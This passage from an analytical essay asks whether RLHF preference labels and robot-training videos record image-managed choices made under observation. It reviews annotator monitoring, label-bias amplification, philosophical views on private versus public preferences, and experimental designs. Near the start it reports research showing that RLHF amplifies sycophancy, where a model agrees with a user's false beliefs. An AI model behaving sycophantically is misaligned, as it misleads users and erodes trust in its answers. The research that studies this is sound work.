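When k is 1, the model reproduces the annotator's choice rates. With stronger training, it comes closer to telling only the joke with the higher reward, so the supervisor's effect grows from 29 percentage points to almost 99. Smaller biases can grow in the same way. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's example, a shift in labels from 50% to 53% changes the fitted difference in reward by 0.12, which would raise the favoured reply's share from 50% to about 77% when k is 10. They stress that no one has yet measured the effect in real systems.

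*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows more generally when training makes a trait more common. It studies sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any trait. Gentle training makes a trait more common if replies with it receive higher rewards on average than replies without it. Under strong training, a few replies with extremely high rewards can matter more than the average. In the paper's experiments, such reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration tested.

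Training has less effect if the original model almost never shows the trait. A change in odds that raises a reply's probability from 50% to 77% would raise it from 1% to only about 3%. A bias in the labels also has little effect if it favours a trait that all the model's replies share, because it then doesn't favour any reply over another.

A developer can produce the same kind of amplification without training the model, by generating several replies and showing the user the one with the highest reward. Suppose half of a chatbot's jokes are clean, and annotators were watched by their supervisors, so their labels have trained the reward model to score every clean joke above every crude one. If the developer generates four jokes per request, the user will see a clean one 94% of the time, even if she would have preferred a crude one.

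## Do existing datasets record image-managed preferences?

If annotators often mark the clean joke as better because a supervisor reads their labels, a chatbot trained on those labels has learned which jokes people will admit to liking. The claim that existing datasets are like this rests on four premises:

1. Annotators and demonstrators believe that someone sees their choices.
2. On the items in question, this belief changes what they choose.
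3. The changes lean in one direction.
4. Nothing in the training process removes them.

If all four hold for the same data, the reward function learned from it partly describes the norms people display in front of others.

The premises may hold for a small part of a dataset and fail for the rest. Suppose a company buys 100,000 labels, of which 5,000 compare replies about sex, race or politics. Eighty per cent of the annotators believe a reviewer will see their answers, and this makes them change one in ten of their labels on these topics, or 400 in total. If 300 of those move towards the more respectable reply and 100 move away, the net shift is 200 labels. That is 0.2% of the dataset, too small to notice in an overall accuracy figure, but it is 4% of the labels on these topics, enough to turn an even split into 54 to 46.

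### Who workers think is watching

Most paid annotators have good reason to believe that someone can watch them work. Mercor says in its contractor policy that the program Insightful takes a few screenshots an hour while a contractor's timer is running. The company looks for idle time, misuse of AI tools and work that shows no genuine effort or reasoning. Contractors who break the rules can lose pay or be suspended from the platform.

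Some projects on Outlier may record video of the screen, according to Centrum.cz, and the platform warns that private messages may appear in the recording. Reuters reports that DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found Outlier's tracking data detailed enough to replay a whole work session as a video. Scale AI rejects the complaints about its tracking. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) noted in early November that regulators had not established wrongdoing.

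The audience can also be larger than a company intended. A data breach at Mercor exposed contractors' biometric data and screenshots of their computers, according to the AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). Annotators who know about the breach might reasonably imagine strangers looking at their work.

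However, most of this monitoring checks whether a person is working, and none of the violations on Mercor's list is a matter of taste. The argument requires an annotator to believe that somebody will form an opinion of her from her labels, and she can be certain that a program takes screenshots without believing that. Ordinary quality control, where a reviewer reads her labels and may reject them, is better evidence for that belief.

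Monitoring can also change a dataset without changing anyone's answers. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes working for an AI-training site whose software treated mouse movement as a sign of productivity. A score below 65% could restrict his access to work, so he kept moving the mouse while he read, and he stopped taking tasks that involved reading or watching videos. This is one man's account, and he doesn't claim to have changed any judgements. But if many people did the same, the labels on long texts would come mainly from those who read quickly or didn't care about their scores. Salomons also writes that he never encountered a human being on the site, so it is unclear whom he would have wanted to impress.

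Annotators often don't know who will receive their labels. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, reports that job posts very often leave out the final client and identify projects by nicknames. An annotator who knows nothing about the client can still tailor her answers to her reviewer, but not to the client.

People who film themselves for robot training wear the camera on their heads, so they can hardly forget that someone will see the footage. Micro1 sends its contractors filming instructions and a list of tasks, and expects at least ten hours of video a week, according to Yang. At another company, Objectways, only about half of the submitted footage is usable. Jacobs reports in *Gig workers are getting paid to film their daily chores* that the staffing company Instawork pays about $80 for roughly two hours of usable video, so its contributors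 know that someone judges whether their footage is usable.

More such footage is coming. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) describes a new platform through which the start-up Memories.ai pays gig workers for first-person video. The company says three leading AI laboratories are among its customers.

Demonstrators know less about the purpose of the footage. Micro1 tells its contractors to film anything they would want a robot to do for them, which encourages them to keep the robot in mind. By contrast, Shoba Kirubakaran, a factory worker interviewed by NPR, didn't know that a robot was involved.

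### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied whether people labelling language-model replies believed a reviewer would read their choices. A company may have run one privately, or one may exist outside the machine-learning literature. Without such an experiment, the second premise depends on evidence from other tasks.

In one of the closest experiments, reported in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), crowdworkers marked the centres of cells in images, and one group was told that their labels would be "shredded". This group's accuracy was 7.2% lower by the stricter of two measures, which required a mark within two pixels of the true centre. More people in this group also dropped out. If careless workers were more likely to leave, as the researchers presume, the true effect was larger.

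Shredding the labels made the work pointless as well as unchecked. But telling another group that the task was meaningful had only a marginal effect on accuracy in the United States and none in India, so accuracy probably fell mainly because nobody would check the work. The experiment supports the view that people take more care when someone will check their work. It doesn't show whether they would also choose a different joke, because the task had right answers and marking a cell doesn't make anyone look tolerant or bigoted.

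*LabelAId* (2024) has a similar limitation. It found that feedback from an AI improved crowdworkers' labels, and speculates that this was partly because the workers felt scrutinised. But the feedback also taught them how to do the task, and the study can't separate the two effects.

Scientific peer review is closer to preference labelling, because reviewers judge quality and often disagree. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (2024) randomly varied whether reviewers for the 2022 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence could see one another's names when they discussed a paper. The 159 survey participants slightly favoured hiding names on average, with a mean of 0.35 on a scale from −2 (strongly for showing names) to +2 (strongly for hiding them).

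The 95% confidence interval given in the paper, −2.36 to 3.08, describes the spread of individual answers. The interval for the average is about 0.14 to 0.56, so reviewers mildly preferred anonymity on average. Wanting to hide one's name from colleagues suggests some concern about what colleagues think, but it doesn't show that reviewers judge papers differently when colleagues can see their names.

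Evidence from settings other than annotation is mixed. People rejected more unfair offers when they knew an AI would learn from their responses, but hiding likes on X hardly changed how many likes controversial accounts received. We can reasonably expect some effect on labels that could embarrass the annotator, but nobody knows how large it is.

### Which way the labels would lean

Even if an audience changes many labels, the changes may cancel out. One annotator might choose the more patriotic of two replies to impress her reviewer, while another avoids it for the same reason. To test whether the changes favor one direction, researchers need to decide in advance which reply looks more respectable. Otherwise, they could interpret any change as a move towards respectability.

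*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) studied language models that imitate survey respondents. Annotators saw only the questions and possible answers from a US election survey. They marked the answer a person would give to appear tolerant, compassionate or fair-minded, the answer that risked disapproval, and a safe answer, usually the middle option or the status quo.

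The same method could work for pairs of chatbot replies. A few people who hadn't seen the labels would mark which reply an annotator would look better for choosing, and the analyst would check whether annotators chose that reply more often when someone was watching. An annotator who doesn't know her reviewer's politics may also choose the blandest reply available, avoiding both the liberal and the conservative one. Politically mixed annotators could then together push a model towards caution, even though they disagree about what is admirable.

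Annotators who work for the same client have another reason to shift their labels in the same direction. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) studied people who tagged misogynistic tweets. One worker said of the labels, "it's whatever you want, you're paying for it". Another said they usually asked for more guidance when instructions were vague, because earlier clients had given too little and then rejected the work.

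These workers described a demand effect rather than concern for their image, but either would make labels reflect the norms of the people in charge.

Annotators are therefore likely to lean the same way within one project, where they all read the same guidelines and answer to the same reviewers. A shared lean is less likely in a dataset that combines labels from annotators in many countries and at many vendors. Nobody has measured it in either case.

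### What the training process removes

The last premise has the best support. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists common errors in preference data and their remedies. For example, developers can reduce a bias towards long answers by controlling for length, and a bias towards confident answers by checking facts.

Some of these remedies might help by accident. For example, if annotators choose long replies to look diligent, controlling for length would remove part of the image term. But the calibration tasks and regular audits that the book suggests for labels that drift over time might make matters worse, because they remind annotators that someone is checking.

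Selecting annotators for agreement can also preserve image-managed preferences in a dataset. According to Lodoen and Orchard, OpenAI chose annotators for its work on GPT-3 who agreed with one another at a high rate (76%), and another team relied on a "super group" who tended to agree with experts. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but an annotator who always picks the respectable reply is also likely to be selected, because she will agree with others who do the same.

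Training can work despite many random label errors. *Aligning to Illusions* found that random swaps had to affect about 16% of labels for a small reward model, and 33% for a larger one, to halve the average reward gap between preferred and rejected replies. However, swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward gaps nearly destroyed the signal. An image term is also most likely to change an annotator's answer on close pairs. Unlike random swaps, it would push labels towards the more respectable reply, so the model would learn a wrong preference instead of a weak one.

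The problem may also shrink if preference labels become less important, which Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge could happen as developers train more on tasks with checkable answers. They add that human judgements remain central to safety training and personalisation, where an annotator's choices are also most likely to reveal something about her.

### Answers without opinions

Three recent papers cast doubt on whether labels reflect stable preferences, but they do not show image management because none of them varied who was watching.

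Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had rated nearly identical items in PRISM and in PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. They counted two scores as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points, as did 20% of the 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of the 673 pairs in PluriHarms. One person gave the same chatbot greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

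The researchers also report that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of her pairs. The overall rate was 20%, so either a minority of annotators supplied many consistent pairs, or the 56% figure leaves out people who were never inconsistent. The figure is therefore weak evidence that most annotators contradict themselves most of the time.

Ghafouri and colleagues then classified 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given conflicting scores to the same reply. They judged that 25 were non-attitudes, answers from people who have no real opinion but respond anyway. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that many survey respondents gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. In another 14 cases, the annotator seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. For example, an annotator might see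 a neutral reply about a celebrity as balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

Image management could not have appeared in the results because there was no category for it. The cases also came only from annotators who had contradicted themselves, so they would not have included a woman who marks the clean joke as better every week because the same supervisor reads her labels.

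The finding with the most direct consequences comes from PluriHarms, where annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful than the others did. The abstract presents this figure as the shift in the average when developers filter out inconsistent annotators, but the results section reports it as the gap between the two groups. If the groups contributed equally, dropping the inconsistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. Filtering did change whether the majority judged a prompt harmful in 18.6% of cases.

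This is good evidence that a dataset's values depend on which annotators a developer keeps. Consistent annotators may simply read more carefully and notice more dangers. Scores close to 100 also leave less room for a 15-point difference, so part of the relationship may be arithmetic. Or some consistent annotators may reliably report more concern than they feel, because calling something harmful is rarely embarrassing. In that case, filtering out inconsistent annotators would increase the share of image-managed labels. The data don't show how much each explanation contributes.

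*Aligning to Illusions* tested whether people notice when someone changes their recorded choice. Fifty participants compared pairs of chatbot replies and then explained their choices. On four trials per participant (200 in total), the next page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants did not object on 91% of these trials, and some praised details that appeared only in the reply they had rejected.

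The swap came after the participants had made their choice, so this part of the study gives no evidence about why they chose as they did. Nine people described the swap in a questionnaire at the end but had never objected to it. They may not have wanted to contradict the researchers, may have thought it was a fault in the website, or may have realised only afterwards. Testing whether an audience mattered would have required a group who believed nobody would read their explanations.

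Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of annotators' psychological state, but their paper contains no new data. They suggest that annotators under lasting strain come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort. If they are right, this preference should grow as annotators see more distressing material, and it should affect models' replies mostly on prompts about distress, not on neutral questions. Testing the first prediction requires records that only companies hold.

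The same reasoning applies to observation. If a vendor introduces screen recording on some projects in August, labels on embarrassing topics in those projects should change that month, while labels on soup recipes should stay the same. This pattern would be suggestive at best, because vendors often change their guidelines and monitoring together.

### How to tell the explanations apart

An annotator who seems to be managing her image may instead have no opinion, be paying little attention, or understand the question differently from her colleagues. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

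| Explanation | She sees the same pair again | She believes nobody will learn her answer | She gets more time | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Her answer often changes | Her answer stays close to random | Little change | Greetings, routine replies and unfamiliar issues |
| Inattention | Her answer often changes | She may read even less carefully | Fewer mistakes | Long replies and rushed tasks |
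| Different reading of "helpful" | Her answer stays the same | Her answer stays the same | Little change | Vague instructions |
| Image management | Her answer stays the same | She chooses the less respectable reply more often | Little change | Choices that reveal something about her |

Repeating a question can identify annotators who have no opinion or aren't paying attention but, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, not those who understand "helpful" differently. A person who always takes the word to mean "informative" will answer consistently. Repetition can't detect image management either. Only the third column, where the annotator believes that nobody will learn her answer, distinguishes image management from the other three.

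Suppose 200 annotators compare a crude joke with a clean one. Half believe their labels are private, and half believe their supervisor will read them. If 62% of the private group but only 33% of the supervised group choose the crude joke, and 73% of each group prefer the same soup recipe, image management is a good explanation. If annotators had no opinion about the jokes, both groups would split about evenly on them. Inattention would also bring the private group closer to an even split on the soup. If annotators disagreed only about what "better" means, the two groups would choose the crude joke at similar rates until someone defined the word.

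A demand effect could also produce the gap in the first case, if annotators think the supervisor wants clean jokes and stop trying to please him when he isn't reading. To distinguish this from image management, researchers could tell some annotators that the client will receive their labels without their names. Annotators who still choose the clean joke are probably trying to please the client, while those who switch to the crude joke were probably worried about their image.

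Inattention is a serious alternative explanation for inconsistent labels. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client sharply cut the time for each task and withheld pay for work that ran over. Outlier has offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours, according to a researcher quoted by Reuters. That leaves about seven minutes a task, even without sleep. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but an annotator can pass an obvious check and still skim the next two responses.

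### The sceptic's case

A sceptic could accept that companies monitor annotators but doubt that this affects many preferences. Most annotators work alone at home and will never meet their reviewers. Their choices, such as between two explanations of a spreadsheet formula or two holiday plans, usually reveal nothing about their character. People in dictator games often behave much the same whether or not an anonymous experimenter can identify them.

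Typical demand effects are also modest. In de Quidt and colleagues' experiments, weak cues about what the researchers wanted shifted behavior by about 0.13 standard deviations. If such cues affect how people divide real money so little, a reviewer's unstated taste in prose may affect labels even less.

The rate of disagreement also supports the sceptic. Lodoen and Orchard report only 63% agreement among Anthropic's annotators. If the annotators split in the same proportion on every pair of replies, about 75 in 100 would have chosen the same reply. A strong, shared wish to look respectable should produce more agreement than this if it affected most pairs, but it could still affect a small group of sensitive pairs without raising the average much.

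The sceptic's case is weakest on anonymity, because annotators are anonymous to the public but not to the platform that pays them. Outlier requires identity documents and videos of workers' faces, according to Reuters. Each choice may be trivial, but a series of rejected labels can cost a worker her income, a risk that people who give away money in a one-off experiment don't face.

The sceptic is probably right about most labels, because most pairs give an annotator nothing to hide. Neither side has direct measurements for the remaining pairs.

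### Facts, values and household chores

Preferences recorded in factual comparisons are probably not image-managed. If only one of two replies adds up a column of figures correctly, choosing it makes the annotator look competent, but she would have chosen it anyway if she had read both. Having a reviewer mainly gives her a reason to read them. The likely exceptions are questions she can't check, where she may pick the more technical reply to seem knowledgeable, and facts that are awkward to endorse, such as an unflattering statistic about an ethnic group.

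Value-laden labels in existing datasets plausibly record image-managed preferences, but this is untested. Judgements about jokes, politics, sex or harm can reveal something about the annotator, who often has a reviewer and a fair idea of what that reviewer considers acceptable. Being observed can change behaviour a lot when people know exactly what the observer wants, as it did for hand cleaning in hospitals. It would be surprising if observation had no effect on sensitive labels, but nobody knows whether it changes one label in a hundred or one in five.

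Some recordings of physical demonstrations almost certainly show managed behaviour. Everyone who wears a camera knows it is there, and the couple in Pasadena stopped cooking steamy dishes because of it. Even when Sunain asks people to behave naturally, they may act out what they think natural behaviour looks like. Companies then discard footage they can't use, which favours people who are good at following the rules.

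It is less clear that image is the main reason. The couple changed their cooking to get paid, and people who narrate their chores may be following instructions or trying to teach. Many robot systems also copy movements without estimating a reward, so they would reproduce the managed behaviour without learning any preference.

How much being filmed matters depends on what the robot is supposed to learn. A woman probably grips a mop the same way whether or not she is filming. But she may move the sofa and clean behind it because strangers will see the video. A system that used the footage to infer how clean she likes her home would then overestimate it.

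## Is the private preference the right target

It seems natural to say that a supervisor biases an annotator's labels if she picks the clean joke over the crude one because he reads them, but few people would say that an auditor biases a nurse who cleans her hands only when he is on the ward, since they would say that he gets her to do her job.

Calling an audience's effect a "bias" implies that the private choice is correct and that the audience distorts it. This may be true of jokes but not of hand cleaning, where being watched may improve what people do. Developers have to decide whether the audience made people's choices worse before they correct labels for its effect.

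### Why the private choice might be the person's own

A person who chooses in private can be honest without risking other people's disapproval. In Kuran's model of preference falsification, which Rasmusen (1998) reviews, people decide what to say by weighing intrinsic utility from the outcome, expressive utility from asserting their individuality, and reputational utility from other people's reactions.

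Suppose a town of 10,000 people votes on a new stadium by a show of hands. One resident doesn't want it, but her vote almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so her opposition hardly affects how she votes. If she values her neighbours' approval more than she dislikes pretending, she votes for the stadium. Her vote then reflects her concern for their approval rather than her view of the stadium. If most residents are in the same position, the town will build a stadium that most of them oppose. An annotator who supplies one label among hundreds of thousands faces much the same trade-off.

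Economists have a related reason to trust choices over statements. Since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1930s, many have inferred what people want from what they choose, an approach known as revealed preference. Someone buying a novel has a reason to choose well because she pays for it and will be the one reading it. She also probably knows her own taste better than an official does.

Strictly speaking, revealed preference doesn't favour private choices. A woman who buys Proust to impress visitors has revealed that she prefers Proust plus their admiration to a romance. But a machine that learns from her purchase can't supply that admiration when it recommends a book for her to read alone. Similarly, the annotator gets her supervisor's approval for choosing the clean joke, but the user who later reads it doesn't. This is perhaps the best reason to call the image term a distortion, since it reflects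 a benefit to the person labelling the output that the person receiving it doesn't share.

However, privacy removes only the present audience. In *The Market and the Forum*, Elster (1986) cites the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The fox wouldn't want the grapes even in private. Elster also lists conformity and habit among the outside causes that can shape what a person wants. A woman whose family mocked girls who liked engineering may avoid it even when nobody would know what she chose.

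### Choices that affect other people

Elster accepts that consumers should get what they choose, but only to the extent that their choices affect nobody else. Voters choose between options that affect everyone, so other people may reasonably object if spite or selfishness decides the result.

If a user's click on a chatbot's reply changes only the replies she will get, she is a consumer. If the company uses the click to train a model for everyone, she is closer to a voter, although the screen looks the same to her in both cases.

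Elster then examines a theory, associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that public argument improves what people want. A speaker can't persuade a public meeting to adopt a plan by saying it would make her richer, so she has to argue that it would benefit everyone. If she keeps arguing this way, she may come to care about the common good, just as Pascal thought people who acted as if they believed in God would come to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this under Elster's phrase "the civilizing force of hypocrisy".

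*Motive Matters*, by the political scientist Michael Neblo, describes a view on which it doesn't matter whether the people who argued for a policy were sincere, as long as the policy survives a free and fair public debate. This view doesn't require anyone's character to improve.

Elster is sympathetic to public argument but doubts that it reliably works. When several plans might benefit everyone, each group may sincerely believe the economic theory that favors the plan giving it an extra benefit. People in groups can also reinforce one another's mistakes, whereas the errors of selfish individuals may partly cancel out. Unanimity might reflect conformity, so he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it. In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, which draws on Belgian negotiations over state reform in 2010–11, Pitseys accepts that publicity can encourage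 conformity and empty rhetoric but argues that the ideal of public deliberation still justifies it.

These arguments give little reason to monitor annotators. A monitored annotator who clicks on the clean joke doesn't have to give a reason, and nobody argues with her, so she faces the pressure to conform that worries Elster without the debate that was supposed to make it worthwhile.

### Laundering preferences

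Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), starts from the problem that if we add up people's preferences and count every satisfaction equally, a sadist's pleasure in cruelty counts as much as a starving person's pleasure in a meal. The usual remedy is to give people rights, which rule out certain results whatever the total. Goodin would rather "launder" preferences by leaving the nasty ones out of the total. In his view, a government disrespects a person merely by counting someone else's wish to humiliate them.

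AI developers have the same two options. They can forbid a chatbot from telling racist jokes, or they can refuse to train on labels that favour such jokes.

Goodin looks to people's own preferences for reasons to launder them, meaning to disregard some of them, so that officials don't simply impose their own values. A smoker may wish that she didn't want cigarettes. A driver who refuses to wear a seat belt probably has plans that depend on staying alive. People may agree to give up their wishes about how others live if others do the same. And someone who takes preferences into account out of sympathy for people has no reason to help a sadist hurt them.

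People also launder their preferences when they make decisions together. Goodin cites anthropologists who found that Thai villagers often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would. They gave more weight to the community's interests as the decision approached. Conscience may explain the shift, but the villagers may also have noticed what their neighbours wanted.

Goodin also cites elections, in which American voters seem to reward politicians for a strong national economy more than for improvements in their own finances. He suggests that people vote on principle because a single vote almost never decides an election, so they have little to gain by voting selfishly. But a selfish voter might also reward a strong national economy, because it is better evidence of a government's competence than her own pay is.

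The resident at the stadium vote also knew that her vote hardly mattered, and she gave in to her neighbours. One likely reason for the difference is that Americans vote in secret. If so, people can make public-spirited choices without an audience, as long as they think the question is about what is good for everyone. An annotator could likewise decide privately which joke a chatbot should tell millions of people.

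Even developers who want laundered preferences therefore have a reason to collect private ones. They can publish a rule for excluding cruel preferences, apply it to private labels, and change it if people object. If annotators have already adjusted their labels for a supervisor, developers can't tell which preferences are missing or why, because they see only the sum of private value and image. The main exception is a discussion that changes what annotators want, since no rule applied afterwards could reproduce its effect.

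### Principles that people can state openly

In his essay on perpetual peace, Kant writes that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, is incompatible with publicity (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Publicity*). For example, a borrower who plans never to repay a loan can't announce the plan and still get the money.

The philosopher Brad Hooker describes the modern version in *Publicity in morality* (2010), in which moral rules must be suitable to be widely known, taught, and used by people to justify their behaviour to one another. This idea is now most often associated with John Rawls, who traced it to Kant.

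The principle behind a choice can pass this test even when the choice looks suspicious because someone would make it only in secret. A person can be embarrassed by a choice and still be willing to defend its principle. For example, a woman who would hate to show anyone her reading list can easily argue in public that people should read whatever harmless books they enjoy. *Making the Ideal Real* (Zinkin, 2016) finds in Kant a moral duty not to keep one's maxims secret, but that duty wouldn't require her to name the books she reads.

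The nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that some actions are right only if they remain secret. Suppose a manager quietly overlooks the late arrivals of an employee whose father is dying. If the whole office knew, others would demand the same treatment and the work would suffer, so she enforces the rule when colleagues are watching. Her secret choice is kinder than her public one and may well be better. In *Secrecy in consequentialism*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend Sidgwick, arguing that consequentialism, which judges actions by their results, sometimes makes it right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly.

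Philosophers still disagree about the publicity requirement. Hooker defends it in a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, while Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the usual arguments for it fail. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defends a version of the objection to moral theories that are supposed to be true but imply that some people shouldn't accept them.

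Sidgwick's argument works better for a manager's single act of kindness than for training an AI. As Goodin points out, policies soon become public knowledge, if only because people infer them from past practice. A chatbot's users can do the same by comparing its replies. Developers who secretly trained a model on people's taste for flattery couldn't count on keeping the secret, so they need a target they could defend if users found out. They might easily defend training a model on which novels people enjoy when nobody is looking, but struggle to defend doing the same with insults.

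### Whether there is a preference underneath

Both sides so far assume that an audience changes or hides an existing preference. Psychologists who study constructed preferences doubt this. In experiments published in 1971 by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, people considered two bets, one with a very good chance of a small win and one with a smaller chance of a bigger win. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate this reversal, partly by using real money, but it persisted.

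The people in these experiments had no obvious image to protect, so their answers seem to have depended on the question itself. Slovic concluded that people often construct a preference while they are answering. On this view, being alone is another situation with its own influences, such as tiredness, boredom and the order of the replies. A developer can record how often an annotator picks the crude joke with and without her supervisor present, but has no reason to treat either rate as her real taste.

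Goodin takes a less radical position. He thinks people have several preference orderings and apply different ones in different settings. A woman may judge a new tax one way as a shopper and another way as a citizen. On this view, she has preferences to discover, but the question of what she prefers has more than one answer.

The constructed view is most convincing when two options are close in value. Hardly anyone would reverse her choice between a 90% chance of $4 and a 90% chance of $400. There is also some evidence that preferences are stable in closer cases. In Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment, about a third of dictators still split the money equally when recipients could easily have attributed a smaller share to chance. Most repeated scores in PRISM were consistent, though this tested repetition, not a change of audience.

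Some choices change with the audience but with little else. Suppose a woman picks romances whenever she is alone and literary novels whenever a colleague is with her, no matter how tired she is or which book the shop puts first. If she were making up her taste on the spot, her tiredness and the order of the books should affect her choices too. Her choices look much more like a settled taste that she hides from her colleagues.

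### Four people and their audiences

The table applies each view, without qualification, to four people who behave differently when someone is watching.

| Person | The private choice is her own | Being seen improves her choice | There is no preference underneath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor who gives only when watched | She wants to keep the money | She should give | She is generous in company and not when alone |
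| Nurse who washes her hands only when watched | She wants to skip washing | She should wash | Her habits depend on who is there |
| Reader ashamed of harmless novels | She wants the novels | She should read the classics she claims to like | Her taste depends on the company |
| Dissident who praises the government in public | She opposes the government | She should praise it | She supports it in public and opposes it at home |

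Each view gives at least one answer that few people would accept. A nurse's private wish to skip washing shouldn't determine the care patients get. It would also be absurd to treat a dissident's praise as her better judgement or as just another mood.

The nurse is the clearest case against using private preferences as the target, because other people bear the consequences and she has taken on a role with duties. A hospital robot shouldn't learn to skip hand cleaning. Her watched behaviour isn't an ideal guide either, because Srigley and colleagues found that an auditor's effect may not extend to patients' rooms. The robot would do better to learn from evidence about infection. The hospital could still use the private record to find where washing is so inconvenient that staff avoid it.

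Elster's rule for consumers gives the right answer for the reader. Her choice affects almost nobody else, so an app that recommends books should learn what she reads in private. The exception would be if she wished she enjoyed the classics, and didn't just want her friends to think she did. She might then welcome an occasional classic among the app's suggestions.

The donor's case is harder because the money is hers but the gift helps others. Suppose an AI assistant manages her bank account and notices that she gives only when colleagues pass round a collection. She may be glad of the push, or she may resent it. The assistant could find out by offering her an automatic, anonymous donation. If she accepts, she wanted to give and needed help to do it, so the assistant can learn from the choices she makes when watched. If she refuses, she was probably giving to win her colleagues' good opinion,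 and the assistant should leave her money alone.

The dissident's public praise is poor evidence of what she wants, because she faces punishment for saying anything else. Nor can the praise be defended on grounds of publicity, because a government that openly said "We jail our critics and count everyone else as a supporter" would destroy the value of the support. But recording her private view may be dangerous, even in a dataset meant to serve her. And if Pascal was right that pretending leads to belief, years of praise may change what she thinks in private. Even a perfectly confidential survey would then record the effects of the threat.

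John Stuart Mill's position on the ballot helps explain why the nurse and the dissident differ. He argued in 1861 that people should generally vote in public, because a vote gives them power over others, which they hold in trust. But he accepted the secret ballot where powerful people could punish voters. An audience is most likely to improve a choice when the choice affects others and the audience can't abuse its power over the chooser.

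### What the annotator is there to do

An annotator's labels affect other people, which is a reason to hold her accountable for them, but she may also need protection from a reviewer who controls her income. The right balance depends on whether she is extending the designers' judgement, supplying independent evidence, or exercising authority on the public's behalf, the three roles Coyne describes. Coyne doesn't discuss who should be able to see the annotator's choices, but each role seems to require a different observation condition.

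If annotators are meant to apply the designers' judgement, the designers should watch them work. OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2022 that they were aligning their InstructGPT models to their own preferences. They answered annotators' questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and selected annotators partly for agreeing with them. An annotator in this role is paid to give the labels the designers want, which would otherwise be a demand effect, and her private preference is irrelevant. Other audiences can still distort her labels, for example if she softens one because colleagues in the chat room might think her prudish.

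If an annotator's job is to supply evidence about facts, she should answer before she learns what anyone else thinks. Suppose five annotators each have a 70% chance of correctly judging a medical claim. If they judge it independently, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the first, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. Annotators may work more carefully if they expect someone to check their reasoning, but the checker shouldn't reveal which answer he hopes for.

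Annotators can also supply evidence about what a community thinks, and privacy matters most when they do. If a developer wants to know whether people find a song offensive, an annotator who doesn't should be able to say so without worrying about her reviewer. The developer may instead want to know what would cause offence in public, which can differ from what people mind in private. Even then, it is better to ask the annotator privately to predict other people's reactions than to watch her and assume that her embarrassment matches theirs.

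Coyne compares annotators who are given authority to a small legislature that gets its standing from being a random or representative sample of the public. Real legislators usually vote openly so that voters can hold them to account. Nobody elects annotators, so a jury is probably a better model. The annotators could argue with one another and publish their reasons and the result, while keeping individual votes secret from the company.

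| What the annotator provides | Who should see her label | What she should not know when she answers | Whether her private preference matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement | The designers | Nothing needs hiding | No |
| Evidence about facts | A checker who cares about accuracy | Other annotators' answers and the answer the company hopes for | No |
| Evidence about what the community thinks | Nobody who can identify her | Other annotators' answers | Yes, if the question is about her own view |
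| A decision on the public's behalf | Nobody at the company who can identify her | Which result the company wants | Only as one consideration among others |

Coyne argues that the first and last roles are inconsistent. A company that removes annotators for disagreeing with its own answers can't also claim that the remaining annotators decide for the public. If it does, it may appear to shift responsibility for a model's harms onto annotators while keeping control of the result. Collecting labels in private wouldn't prevent this if the company had already chosen annotators who agree with it.

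Developers can also make annotators' judgements less independent by trying to help them. Anthropic's researchers wrote in 2022 that they mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. But they also discussed hard cases with annotators on Slack. Coyne thinks this diluted the annotators' judgement with the researchers' own, though perhaps it was necessary.

Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of judgement. He would mostly let designers settle a chatbot's tone, use annotators' judgements as evidence about drug doses, and give the public a binding say on whether a chatbot should take a position on a disputed election. One annotator might therefore need different observation conditions for different tasks. She could judge tone with a designer reading her labels, assess doses before seeing anyone else's answers, and vote on the election question without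 anyone at the company being able to link the vote to her.

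## Ways to measure and reduce the effect

A company can measure how much an audience changes its preference labels by randomly choosing which annotators have an audience. It could run this experiment within its ordinary labelling work, so the main cost would be the labels themselves.

### An experiment with three audiences

Suppose a company asks annotators to compare pairs of chatbot replies and randomly assigns each annotator to one of three groups. It tells the first group that it will delete their names before anyone reads their labels. It tells the second that a reviewer will read their labels with their names attached, and the third that it will publish their names and labels online. The company should do what it tells each group, partly because annotators who catch it lying will not believe its next promise of anonymity.

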